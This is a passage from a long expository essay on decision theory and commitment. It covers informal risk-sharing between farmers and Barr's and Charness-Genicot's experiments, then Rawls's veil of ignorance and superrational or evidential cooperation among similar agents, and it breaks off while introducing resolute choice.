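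Another commenter doubted that mutual gain explains much of the benefit. When every future self would gain from a trade, selves who are similar enough and reason evidentially may manage it without any fixing of values. Fixing values mostly adds one-way transfers from selves well placed to help to selves well placed to receive help, so some selves predictably lose. The commenter still thought such transfers worthwhile on balance.

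The copying case is a transfer of this kind, but it is easier to defend than the creature fixing its values on Monday. The original gives both copies equal weight, whereas the creature on Monday gives no weight to joy. Strotz's practical advice relied on a similar distance. He would trust people to decide how much to save and spend for the rest of their lives, provided the decision took effect only a couple of years later.

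Still, impartiality was the original's reason for the plan, and the chooser may not share it. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that rationality requires any consistency between a person's choices at different times. Someone who accepts this can agree that the original's plan was fair to both copies and still ask why the chooser, who now cares about only one of them, should carry it out.

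## Agreements between people: the lucky party who wants to leave

People face the same problem when they agree to share good luck before they know who will have it, and economists can observe what they do afterwards. Suppose a fair coin decides each season which of two neighbouring farmers harvests 100 sacks of grain, while the other harvests nothing. They can't store grain, and a farmer who consumes *c* sacks gets a utility of √*c*, so each extra sack adds less than the one before.

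A farmer alone has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 a season. If two farmers always split the harvest, each consumes 50 sacks and gets √50, or about 7.07. Before the coin lands, both therefore want to share. Afterwards, the lucky farmer can get 10 by leaving, which is 2.93 more than by staying, so if there is only one season, a selfish farmer who is free to leave will always do so.

Unlike the person who steps into the copying machine, the lucky farmer never cared about whoever would receive the grain. They promised to give some away only because they might have lost the coin toss and needed it themselves, and they now know they won.

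### When news destroys insurance

The farmers can insure each other only while neither knows how the coin will land. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of risk-averse people whose wealth depends on which of two states of the world occurs. If someone announces the true state before they have traded, those who happen to own claims on that state become rich and the others' claims become worthless. He concluded that such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded to the positions they want, after which they would have no reason to fear the announcement.

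If a forecaster names the lucky farmer before the two reach an agreement, that farmer won't sign, and each farmer is back to an average of 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks is also worth √25 = 5, so each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent the forecast. If they have already signed an agreement that neither can leave, the forecast is harmless.

An unreliable forecast does less damage. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time, and the farmers can still trade claims on the harvest at fair odds. The farmer it favours can exchange an 80 per cent chance of 100 sacks for 80 sacks with certainty, and the other gets 20 with certainty. Their utilities are 8.94 and 4.47, for an average of 6.71. They can still insure against the forecast being wrong, but they can no longer insure against it favouring the other farmer.

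Early knowledge can still be very valuable when only one person has it. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, a trader who privately learns the true state raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they also speculate, and this gain comes entirely from other traders. If everyone learns it at once, expected utility stays at 9.54, because all the traders start with the same holdings and have nothing to exchange.

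Hirshleifer acknowledged that the conclusion changes when people can use the news to produce more. A farmer who expects a failed harvest might plant a hardier crop. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one model. Public information helps people prepare for their own shocks, but it also leaves them with less risk to trade with each other. Under some conditions it does more harm than good, even if it is free and accurate.

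### Efficient before, efficient after

An arrangement is efficient if no feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Holmstrom and Myerson recognise that whether an arrangement is efficient can depend on when one judges it. The ex ante test compares what each person can expect on average, while the interim test compares what they can expect in each position they might occupy.

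| | Either farmer, before the coin lands | Lucky farmer | Unlucky farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Equal sharing | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

Letting the lucky farmer keep the whole harvest fails the ex ante test, because equal sharing is better for both farmers. But it passes the interim test, because any sharing takes something from whoever is lucky. Every arrangement that is efficient ex ante is also efficient at the interim stage, because a change that helped people in some positions and hurt them in none would also raise their average beforehand.

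Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if people who know their positions would not unanimously reject it, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. The farmers would never unanimously reject equal sharing, since the unlucky one always wants to keep it. But the lucky one can still abandon the agreement if leaving doesn't require a vote.

### What repetition can enforce

Farmers who meet every season have something to lose by leaving. Let *k* be the discount factor, so that a farmer gives next season's utility *k* times the weight of this season's, and suppose that if either farmer leaves, they never share again. The one who leaves gains 2.93 now but loses an average of 7.07 − 5 = 2.07 in every later season. Staying is at least as good if

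2.93 ≤ 2.07 × (*k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …) = 2.07 × *k*/(1 − *k*),

which requires *k* to be at least about 0.59. The chooser in the copying case decides only once, so it has no later seasons to lose.

The discount factor can also include the chance that the arrangement will continue. The agreement only holds if the farmers don't know which season will be their last. If they knew, the lucky farmer would leave in that season. The lucky farmer in the season before would then have no future sharing to protect and would leave too, and so on back to the first season.

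The threat also has to be severe. If the farmers resumed sharing after one season apart, a lucky farmer who left would gain 2.93 and lose at most 2.07. Two seasons apart would deter only farmers with a *k* of 0.79 or more, and three seasons only those with a *k* of 0.67 or more. But during exclusion both farmers drop from 7.07 to 5, so the innocent one would do better to forgive and start again, and a lucky farmer who expects this has no reason to stay.

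Less patient farmers can still share something. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity Without Commitment*, work out the best arrangement that two self-interested households can sustain through repetition alone. It reduces the transfer until the lucky household is just willing to make it. Suppose *k* is 0.5, so that all later seasons together count as much as the present one. Equal sharing then fails, because the lucky farmer would lose 2.93 now and expect to gain only 2.07 later. If they hand over only 36 sacks, they keep 64 and get 8, which is 2 less than if they had kept everything. The other farmer gets 6. The average is now 7 a season, 2 more than being alone, so the lucky farmer's loss today exactly matches what they expect to gain later.

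Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, give the general condition. For the farmers, the largest transfer *t* that the lucky one will make, up to an equal split, solves

(1 − *k*/2) · √(100 − *t*) + (*k*/2) · √*t* = (1 − *k*/2) · 10.

| Discount factor | Sacks the lucky farmer hands over | Average utility per season |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5.98 |
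| 0.4 | 22 | 6.76 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.00 |
| 0.59 or more | 50 | 7.07 |

Partial sharing brings most of the benefit because the first few sacks matter most to someone who has none. For the same reason, these farmers share at least a little at any *k* above zero. If each also had a secure 25 sacks a season from elsewhere, they could manage alone, so the agreement would be less valuable and leaving more attractive. They would then share nothing unless *k* was above 0.62, and would split the harvest equally only from about 0.82.

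In 1996 the economist Narayana Kocherlakota studied the more general case, in which what people receive can depend on what has happened before. According to Charness and Genicot, the solution for a fixed total income is to give a person who would otherwise leave just enough to make them stay, and then to keep that division until somebody is again tempted to leave. With harvests of several sizes, a farmer who earned a larger share in a very good year would keep it through some ordinary years. In the two-farmer example, history stops mattering once each farmer has been lucky at least once, and after that the lucky farmer hands over the same amount every time.

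The farmers may still not share, because if neither expects the other to give anything, neither has a reason to start. Coate and Ravallion's arrangement is the best one the farmers could sustain, but they may not reach it.

A third party can help by holding some of the grain. In *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow* (Karaivanov, 2026), an insurer can withhold a limited part of a person's income, which eases the commitment problem and can even make full insurance possible. Suppose a mill kept back part of every harvest, and a farmer who left the agreement forfeited it. With a *k* of 0.5, holding 17 sacks would be enough to sustain equal sharing, whereas in a single season it would take 50. Karaivanov finds that escrow doesn't help when the obstacle is that people can hide their income. In this example, holding back grain wouldn't make a farmer admit how large the harvest was.

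### Villagers who could quit after winning

*Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) describes an experiment that gave people in 23 Zimbabwean villages the lucky farmer's choice. On the first day, each villager chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of 400 or nothing. A day of casual labour paid about 200. A researcher hid a blue counter in one hand and a yellow one in the other, and villagers who picked the hand with the blue counter won the higher amount.

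They played again the next day. In 20 of the villages, people could first form groups that would pool their winnings and divide them equally. In some villages, members could not leave their group. In others, they could quit in secret after seeing their own result. In a third set, they could quit only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

| Rule | Villagers | Share who joined a group | Winners in groups | Winners who quit |
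|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 216 | 69% | – | – |
| Secret exit | 157 | 41% | 32 | 7 |
| Public exit | 183 | 36% | 34 | 1 |

Members decided at the interim stage whether to quit, when they knew only their own winnings. Take two people who both chose the gamble that paid either 300 or 60. A winner gets 300 for certain by quitting, but an average of 240 by staying: 300 if the partner also won and 180 if not. A loser gets 60 by quitting and an average of 120 by staying. No loser in either set of villages quit.

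More surprisingly, 25 of the 32 winners stayed even though they could have left in secret, as a selfish winner would have done. In a group of two, the partner could not have proved that the winner had left, and in a larger group the others might have worked out that somebody had quit but not who. However, Barr warns that these people were not a random sample, because villagers may have kept anyone they distrusted out of their groups. The low rate of quitting is therefore evidence about people whom others had already accepted as partners.

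The possibility of betrayal did much more harm before the draw than after it. It cut the share of people who joined a group from 69 to 41 per cent, deterring far more people than ever quit. It also led people to choose safer gambles. When nobody could leave, over a quarter of the villagers chose one of the two riskiest gambles, which also had the highest average payoffs. Only 10 to 13 per cent did so under the other two rules.

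Public exit almost eliminated quitting, but the share of people who joined was slightly lower than with secret exit. No group had more than five members, whereas groups of ten formed under secret exit. Barr and Garance Genicot offered two explanations in a later analysis, *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*. Punishing a neighbour may harm the people who do it, so they avoid agreements that might require it. Or people may fear that they will give in to temptation, and stay out of groups to keep themselves from doing so.

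Barr, Dekker and Fafchamps (2011), in *Who Shares Risk with Whom under Different Enforcement Mechanisms?*, compared the groups in 14 of the villages with records of kinship and association membership. Fellow members of funeral societies, cooperatives and similar bodies often grouped together under the other rules, but tended to avoid each other when exit was public. In-laws and people of the same religion became more likely to share. The difference may be that a quarrel can break up a cooperative but doesn't stop people from being in-laws. This fits the idea that people were protecting relationships they could lose, although it doesn't show whether they distrusted their partners or themselves.

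The only person who quit in public was visiting the village and took a bus back to town a few hours later. One case proves little, but she was leaving so soon that she had less to fear from the villagers than any other player did.

A game with counters may not resemble real insurance. In five of the villages, Barr could compare the experimental groups with reports of who had actually helped whom. The two were correlated in four of these villages, though only at the lenient 10 per cent significance level.

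### Does a longer future make people share more?

The villagers pooled their winnings only once, so their behaviour can't show whether the expected length of a relationship affects sharing. Charness and Genicot tested this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who were paired anonymously. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each pair received 200 units on top of a fixed income, and each could then send money to the other. After each round, the pairs continued with a probability of 80 per cent in some sessions and 90 per cent in others. The experimenters paid everyone for a single round drawn at random, so that players couldn't rely on good and bad luck evening out.

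Lucky players sent an average of 24 units when the chance of continuing was 80 per cent, and 49 when it was 90 per cent. With equal fixed incomes, complete insurance would have required 100. Lucky players sent nothing in 35 per cent of cases in the shorter games and 24 per cent in the longer ones.

Charness and Genicot also measured how much risk each player would take in a separate investment task, and used the results to calculate the largest transfers that selfish players could sustain. For pairs with equal fixed incomes, these maximums compare with the median transfers as follows.

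| Players | Chance of continuing | Calculated transfer | Median actual transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk-averse | 80% | 0 | 15 |
| More risk-averse | 80% | 12 | 20 |
| Less risk-averse | 90% | 31 | 20 |
| More risk-averse | 90% | 100 | 70 |

Transfers rose with the chance of continuing and with players' dislike of risk, as the model implies. Simple generosity would not explain either pattern, because a kind person has no less reason to help somebody they may not meet again. But players gave more than selfish people would when the chance of continuing was low, and less than they could have sustained when it was high. They also gave more to partners whose first transfer had been large, so the arrangement held together partly because players responded to how their partners had behaved.

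Lucky players sent about 34 units when the players' fixed incomes differed and 48 when they were the same. This contradicts the model, which implies that unequal fixed incomes should usually increase sharing because a poorer player has more to lose from being left alone. Charness and Genicot suggest that equal players may find it easier to settle on a pattern of giving, or may identify with each other more.

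Outside the laboratory, agreements to share risk face other obstacles besides the temptation to leave. Ligon and Schechter, in *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish Between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, ran giving games in rural Paraguay and found that limited commitment alone could not explain how people played. They also had to assume that people could hide what they invested.

### Choosing behind a veil

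Political philosophers have used a situation like the farmers' before the coin lands to test what is just. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, they would not know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or education. David Gauthier, by contrast, based morality on a bargain between people who know their own positions.

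The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device. He argued that a person with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest average utility. Rawls thought people behind the veil should not rely on such odds, and expected them to protect whoever would be worst off.

The two approaches agree about the farmers as long as the total harvest is fixed, because an equal split gives both the highest average utility and the highest minimum. They can disagree if sharing affects how hard people work. Suppose each farmer gets 49 sacks under strict equality, while under a looser rule the lucky farmer works harder and gets 121 and the other gets 16. Strict equality gives each a utility of 7. The looser rule gives 11 and 4, an average of 7.5. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the looser rule and Rawls's favours equality.

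*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of what people choose and whether they stand by it. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each participant gathered trees in a group of four, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants took them for people. Some positions in the group had far more trees than others.

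Participants chose a rule under which the assistant would either help those in the poorest positions or gather as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who already had the most. Some chose before they knew their own position and others afterwards. In four of the five studies, not knowing raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by a factor of between 2.2 and 9.3. The other study, which labelled the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant effect.

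After the task, the experimenters moved everyone to a random new position and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. The revealing answers came from people whose rule had helped them in the old position but would not help them in the new one. In the second study, the following shares kept their rule.

| Rule first chosen | Chose without knowing their position | Chose knowing their position |
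|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Gather as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Two thirds of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off still supported this when it no longer benefited them. The comparison with the right-hand column is partly between people with different motives for their first choice, so it doesn't establish that the veil made people more loyal. Those in the right-hand column who chose to help the worst-off already knew they were among the worst-off. Many presumably chose out of self-interest, and then dropped the rule for the same reason.

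The veil also didn't make people more loyal to the other rule, which suggests that people kept to their choice because of the reason behind it. Participants who had mentioned fairness when explaining a choice made behind the veil were more likely to keep it under temptation, with odds 3.3 to 7.6 times as high in the first three studies. In the study where participants knew that the other players were programs, the veil still affected what they chose but did not significantly affect whether they kept to it.

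This bears only indirectly on betrayal, because the participants had made no promises and were answering a new question about a new position, not deciding whether to hand over something they had just won. Weidinger and colleagues also told PsyPost that they would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures, and for other uses of AI (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

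In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people behind the veil must consider the "strains of commitment". They know that their agreement is final and that they will have to live by it whatever position they turn out to occupy, so they cannot in good faith accept principles they doubt they could honour if things went badly for them. Rawls used this against the principle of maximising average utility, which may require some people to accept worse lifelong prospects because others gain more. Under the looser farming rule, the unlucky farmer has to live on 16 sacks so that a neighbour can have 121.

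With equal sharing, however, the lucky farmer feels the strain. Rawls could answer that this strain is lighter, because a farmer who shares still has 50 sacks, while one who receives nothing has no reason to value the arrangement. He also assumed that people have a sense of justice and can rely on one another to keep to principles they have all accepted. The winners who stayed in their groups when they could have quit in secret give this assumption some support.

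Rawls's condition is much stricter for farmers without a sense of justice. They can promise in good faith only what each will be willing to hand over when lucky. That is 36 sacks if they give all later seasons together as much weight as the present one, and nothing if they will never meet again.

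## What similarity between agents can sustain once positions are known

Farmers who meet every season share grain because leaving would make them worse off later. Agents who meet only once don't have this incentive, but if they reason in the same way, each can expect the other to decide as it does. That may be enough to make them cooperate even after they know their positions.

### When both copies choose

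Suppose the copying machine again produces two selfish copies, but now both have a choice. Each copy wakes, sees whether it is in the left-hand or right-hand bed, and either keeps 1 unit or gives the other copy 2. They can't communicate, and they choose only once. The left-hand copy's payoffs are as follows, and the right-hand copy's mirror them.

| | Right-hand copy keeps | Right-hand copy gives |
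|---|---|---|
| Left-hand copy keeps | 1 | 3 |
| Left-hand copy gives | 0 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A copy gets 1 unit more by keeping, whatever the other copy does, so a causal decision theorist keeps. Two copies that both reason causally get 1 unit each, when they could have had 2 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

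An evidential decision theorist sees no such conflict between exact copies. The copies will almost certainly decide alike, so the only realistic outcomes are that both give and get 2 units each, or neither gives and they get 1 unit each. Each copy therefore gives. Knowing which bed it is in makes no difference, because the options and stakes are the same in both.

The copies don't have to be certain of this. If a copy thinks the other will match its choice with probability *q*, giving is worth 2*q* and keeping is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*, so it gives whenever *q* is above 3/4. More generally, let keeping bring *a* units, let giving bring the other party *b*, and let *c* be how much more likely the other is to give if this copy gives. An evidential decision theorist gives whenever

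*c* · *b* > *a*.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on copies, and called this way of reasoning superrationality. On his account, rational people work out an answer more than they choose it, as a pupil works out 507 divided by 13. If they all have the same information, they will all get the same answer, so each need only ask which shared answer would be best.

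In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) adapts Hofstadter's experiment into a donation game for twenty people. Each can cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives only themselves $5. Each receives $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Oesterheld prefers to argue from the participants' similar ways of thinking rather than their shared rationality, because they will rarely have anyone to assure them that they are all rational.

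Critics object that a choice can be a sign of something good without helping to bring it about. In a standard example, a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, but chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among those with the gene and from 11 to 8 per cent among everyone else. Anyone who avoided gum because chewing is a bad sign would raise their own risk of death. Oesterheld replies that the gene is a common cause of the chewing and the abscesses, whereas similar agents choose alike because they carry out the same reasoning. Someone who decides whether to chew by studying the figures may also learn nothing about their genes from that decision, since the people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. These replies distinguish the gum case from the case of similar agents, but a causal decision theorist can accept them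 and still insist that neither agent affects what the other does.

Before the copying, as in Halperin's example of the clones, the same theorist would have committed both copies to giving.

### What agents can know without losing the correlation

Oesterheld imagines a participant in the donation game called Dennis, who would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But Dennis arrives at this rule only because it suits him, and another participant, Dana, has the same kind of reason to exempt herself. If Dennis acts on his reason, he should expect everyone else to act on theirs, so they will all defect and he will gain no advantage from knowing who he is.

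Information about what the others will do is more damaging to cooperation. In another of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who predicts people's answers almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own answer now gives almost no evidence about theirs, and defecting earns $7 while cooperating earns $2. The postal worker tells all the participants something similar, and most of them defect because of it. They would also have defected if told that everyone else would cooperate. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

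But knowing their positions sometimes helps similar agents. Hofstadter's article begins with an oil trillionaire writing to twenty leading thinkers. In Oesterheld's version, any of them may reply, and if exactly five do, each of the five wins a billion dollars. If the thinkers all reason alike and simply decide whether to reply, either all of them reply or none do, and nobody wins. Their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of 1/4, which produces exactly five replies about 20 per cent of the time and gives each thinker about a 5 per cent chance of winning.

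If the letters were numbered from 1 to 20, the thinkers could follow the rule that the first five reply. Before seeing their numbers, each would have a 25 per cent chance of winning. The other fifteen would have no reason to break the rule afterwards, because a sixth reply would only cancel the prize. The thinkers would still need a way to settle on this rule rather than one that favoured the last five.

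### Linkings between agents who differ

Fourny (2017) gives superrationality a formal basis in symmetric games, where all players face the same situation. He proves that superrational play meets two conditions that other theorists had proposed for players who assume their choices depend on one another. But real agents are seldom in perfectly symmetric situations, and Armstrong designed anthropic decision theory partly to cover agents who differ.

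Armstrong first imagines a brand that forces its bearer to cooperate with every other bearer. A causal decision theorist who is already separate from the other agents has no reason to take the brand, but a common ancestor would want all of them to have it. Armstrong thinks agents can achieve much the same result through their beliefs about each other's decisions.

A linking, in his terminology, is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents can reach. "We will decide alike" and "we will decide differently" are both linkings. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who both believe it will reach decisions that make it true. Suppose both copies in the prisoner's dilemma believe they will decide alike. Each expects 2 units from giving and 1 from keeping, so both give, which makes their belief true. If they believe they will decide differently, each expects 0 from giving and 3 from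 keeping, so both keep, which makes their belief false.

An agent who follows anthropic decision theory implements a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. It then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities of the possible worlds without adjusting them by SSA or SIA.

A linking can be self-confirming without favouring cooperation. Armstrong notes that causal decision theorists can also be described as accepting a linking, in which the other agent will maximise utility as if the two decisions were independent. If both copies believe this, both keep, and the belief is true. The argument for the cooperative linking is that it makes both copies richer. Armstrong presents his theory as a way to obtain such gains, not as the ideal theory of rational choice.

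His example of agents who differ uses the coupon that pays £1 if the coin falls tails. One agent exists after heads and two after tails. Apart from the colour of the coupon, they care only about how much money goes to a common cause. Each agent has an independent even chance of liking the colour, which makes a coupon worth 5p more to that agent. The most each kind of agent will pay depends on whether it assumes both will decide alike or considers only its own coupon.

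| | If it assumes they decide alike | If it considers only its own coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about the colour | 66.7p | 50p |
| Likes the colour | 71.7p | 55p |

At 60p, agents who assume they will decide alike all buy, so the assumption is correct. They make the profit that a causal halfer would pass up. At 75p, both kinds of agent refuse to buy, whatever they assume.

The assumption that both agents will decide alike fails at prices between 66.7p and 71.7p. At 70p, an agent who makes this assumption buys if it likes the colour and refuses if it doesn't. When there are two agents, their tastes differ half the time, and then one buys while the other refuses, so the assumption is false. They therefore have to consider their coupons separately, which leads both to refuse and so to act alike.

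In this example, a small difference between agents does only a little harm. If the colour were worth 1p instead of 5p, cooperation would fail across a range of only 1p. But the agents' interests here are almost the same. Where interests conflict more, agents may disagree about who should get most of the gains, and Armstrong says his theory is incomplete without an agreed method of dividing them.

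### When only one side can act

The original copying case involves only one decision, so a linking has nothing to restrict. In the formula above, *c* is zero, and no gift, however large, gives the chooser a reason to give up its unit.

More choosers wouldn't help. Suppose a thousand people step into a thousand machines, and all the choosers are certain to decide alike. If they all give, a thousand recipients gain 2 units each and the choosers gain nothing. A chooser's decision is evidence about what other choosers will do, but all the gifts go to recipients.

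But repayment can come from someone other than the recipient. Suppose three copies are arranged in a ring, and each can give up 1 unit to give the next one 2. No copy can repay the one that helped it, but if all three decide alike, a copy that gives up 1 unit also receives 2. Oesterheld similarly argues that one may have reason to help those who can never help in return, if doing so makes similar help more likely from others who can give it.

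If the ring is broken, the first copy can give to the second and the second to the third, but nobody can give to the first. The first copy knows it will receive nothing and keeps its unit. The second copy can work this out, so it no longer expects its own generosity to be matched and keeps its unit too.

Similarity can therefore sustain an exchange only if those who give also stand to receive from someone who decides as they do. A one-way transfer needs something more, such as a device that binds the chooser in advance, a reason to carry out a plan for its own sake, or updateless choice, which its defenders claim covers such transfers.

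### The minority in the red rooms

Knowing one's position can also undermine cooperation when everyone has a choice. Suppose an organiser randomly pairs a large population of similar agents to play the two-copy game once. Ninety-nine per cent of the agents wake in blue rooms and 1 per cent in red rooms. Each knows the colour of its own room but not its partner's.

If everyone gives, everyone receives 2 units. But an agent in a red room may reason that its choice is evidence only about the other red-room agents, since only they belong to a minority small enough to lose little by defecting together. If the red-room agents all keep, they lose one another's gifts but still receive gifts from almost everyone else.

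| Rule | Agent in a red room | Agent in a blue room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red rooms keep, blue rooms give | 2.98 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| Everyone keeps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blue-room agents can foresee this, but they have no good response, because keeping as well would get them 1 unit instead of 1.98. With these payoffs, a group that makes up a share *s* of the population gets 2*s* from giving and 1 from keeping, so it does better by giving only if it contains more than half of all the agents.

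Dennis couldn't exempt himself because Dana could reason in the same way, but the red-room agents can, because the blue-room agents are so numerous that they would lose by copying them. Two players could still cooperate even if one were in a red room and the other in a blue room, since neither would be part of a minority.

The outcome is less clear if every agent has a different serial number. Each would then be in a minority of one and could reason that this makes defection safe. An agent who defected on these grounds should therefore expect the others to defect too, just as Dennis should.

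In a related puzzle, two agents cooperate with those who reason as they do, and a third is a causal decision theorist. An organiser picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and neither player can tell which kind of agent it is facing. If a gift is now worth 3 units, the two similar agents have a reason to give. Each has an even chance of meeting the other, so giving is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 if both kept their unit. The causal agent keeps its unit and always meets someone who gives, so it gets 1 + 3 = 4.

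If the causal agent became a cooperator, all three would expect 3 units, so the causal agent would lose 1 unit by changing. This is a problem for the argument that cooperative decision theories are worth recommending because a causal decision theorist would want to adopt one.

They can reply that the causal agent profits more from its position than from its way of reasoning. Any agent benefits when its partners believe their choices are correlated with its own and it knows they aren't. The red-room agents have this advantage even though they follow the same decision theory as everyone else. But the reply doesn't resolve the whole puzzle, because a single cooperator among two causal agents gets no such advantage. It knows that its partner will keep, so it keeps too, and everyone gets 1.

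Defenders of cooperation can also reply that agents in red rooms should ignore their colour and go on giving if they learned it only after settling on a way of deciding. Beforehand, a rule that everyone gives was worth 2 units to each agent, and a rule that exempted red rooms was worth 1.99. On this view, a colour could justify different behaviour only if the agent had taken it into account from the start. This would restore cooperation, but not through similarity alone, because the agent in the red room would have to disregard what it knows about its colour and lose 0.98 units by doing so.

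### Partners who will never meet

Oesterheld proposes that superrational cooperation could extend to agents in distant parts of the universe. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who think about such problems in similar ways but have different values. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. They could produce either 1 more unit of value by their own standards or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value things like art and science. Elsewhere, an art lover who already has plenty of art may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what they value. If the two reason alike, each has reason to help the other's cause, even though neither will see the result.

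In Oesterheld's simplest model, all agents are certain to decide alike. Each can produce *a* units of value by its own standards, or *b* units for each of *k* others picked at random. If they all help, each agent receives help *k* times on average, so helping is better whenever *kb* is greater than *a*. Real correlations would be far weaker, but Oesterheld argues that the number of agents could make up for this. If one agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by 1 percentage point, it can expect 10 million more cooperators.

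Having many of these agents helps someone who wants less suffering everywhere, because that person can benefit from what any of them does. It would not help a selfish copy that can receive gifts from only one other copy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, now calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to CLR's *Overview*, it is not currently one of the group's research priorities.

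The proposal becomes harder to carry out when agents know how common their values are. Suppose 90 agents hold one set of values and 10 hold another. Each agent can produce either 1 unit of value by its own standards or 2 units by the other group's.

| What the agents do | Units for the majority's values | Units for the minority's values |
|---|---|---|
| All serve their own values | 90 | 10 |
| All serve the other group's values | 20 | 180 |
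| The whole minority and 12.5 of the majority serve the other group's values | 97.5 | 25 |

The majority would lose 70 units under a simple rule of helping the other side, so agents who knew they were in the majority would reject it. Both groups gain if the whole minority helps the majority and between 5 and 20 majority agents help the minority in return. Differences in power cause the same problem. Oesterheld notes that a millionaire would lose by giving a beggar's goals equal weight, since the millionaire would spend half of a fortune on them and get little back. He suggests that all the cooperators maximise one weighted sum of everyone's values. The weights would be set so that each cooperator expects to gain equally, perhaps by making them proportional to the resources behind each set of values.

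*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem in which the parties are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. Treutlein argues that distant agents might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains. Under this solution, an average of 12.5 majority agents would help the minority in the example above. But the gains from cooperation shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the other exists. Treutlein also finds that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable, because some cooperators can do better by departing from it together.

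Oesterheld uses an example about cake to show how much can depend on when agents learn their positions. One agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and another likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will be able to press one of two buttons on a cake machine. One button gives some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other gives 20 per cent more to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which. Suppose the smaller amount is one cake, worth 2 units to the agent who prefers its flavour and 1 unit to the other.

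| What they do | Agent who prefers the flavour | Other agent | Average for each beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to the agent who prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents favour sending all the cake to whoever turns out to prefer it. Once they know, the agent who doesn't prefer it gets nothing from this rule and would be better off with no agreement. They can still exchange cakes, because both gain from that and each can expect the other to do the same. Similarity therefore preserves 0.3 of the 0.7 units that the best policy would have added for each agent.

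Oesterheld recommends that agents commit themselves to the original compromise before they learn anything that would make them want to revise it. He doubts that distant cooperators would often face this temptation, since they know so little about the universe as a whole.

CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality) is more sceptical. Even people who have hardly considered the question probably have a rough idea of whether their values are likely to benefit from a compromise. They may also misjudge which rule they are following. Someone with popular values might think it impartial to support whatever most value systems favour, when the rule attracts them only because it favours their own values. People with unusual values don't have that reason to adopt it. Similarly, someone who commits to a compromise because they expect to gain from it has no reason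 to think that people who expect to lose will also commit.

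## Resolute choice: keeping to a plan because it was adopted

In Dai's example, the chooser has no reason to give based on similarity, because nobody else has a decision to make. But the chooser remembers being the original. If the original resolved before the copying that whoever became the chooser would give, the chooser might have a reason to give simply because it had made that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he called people who act on such reasons resolute choosers.

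### Three ways through a decision tree

Strotz had already described two other kinds of chooser. Myopic choosers do whatever looks best at each point, without asking whether they will stick to their plans. Sophisticated choosers consider only the plans they predict they will carry out. Resolute choosers adopt the plan that looks best at the start and then follow it, even where they would choose differently if deciding afresh.

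Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* applies all three to an example of McClennen's, based on choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in 1979. A person first chooses Up or Down. Down gives a 34 per cent chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. Up gives a 34 per cent chance of reaching a second choice and otherwise nothing. The second choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with a probability of 33/34 and otherwise nothing.

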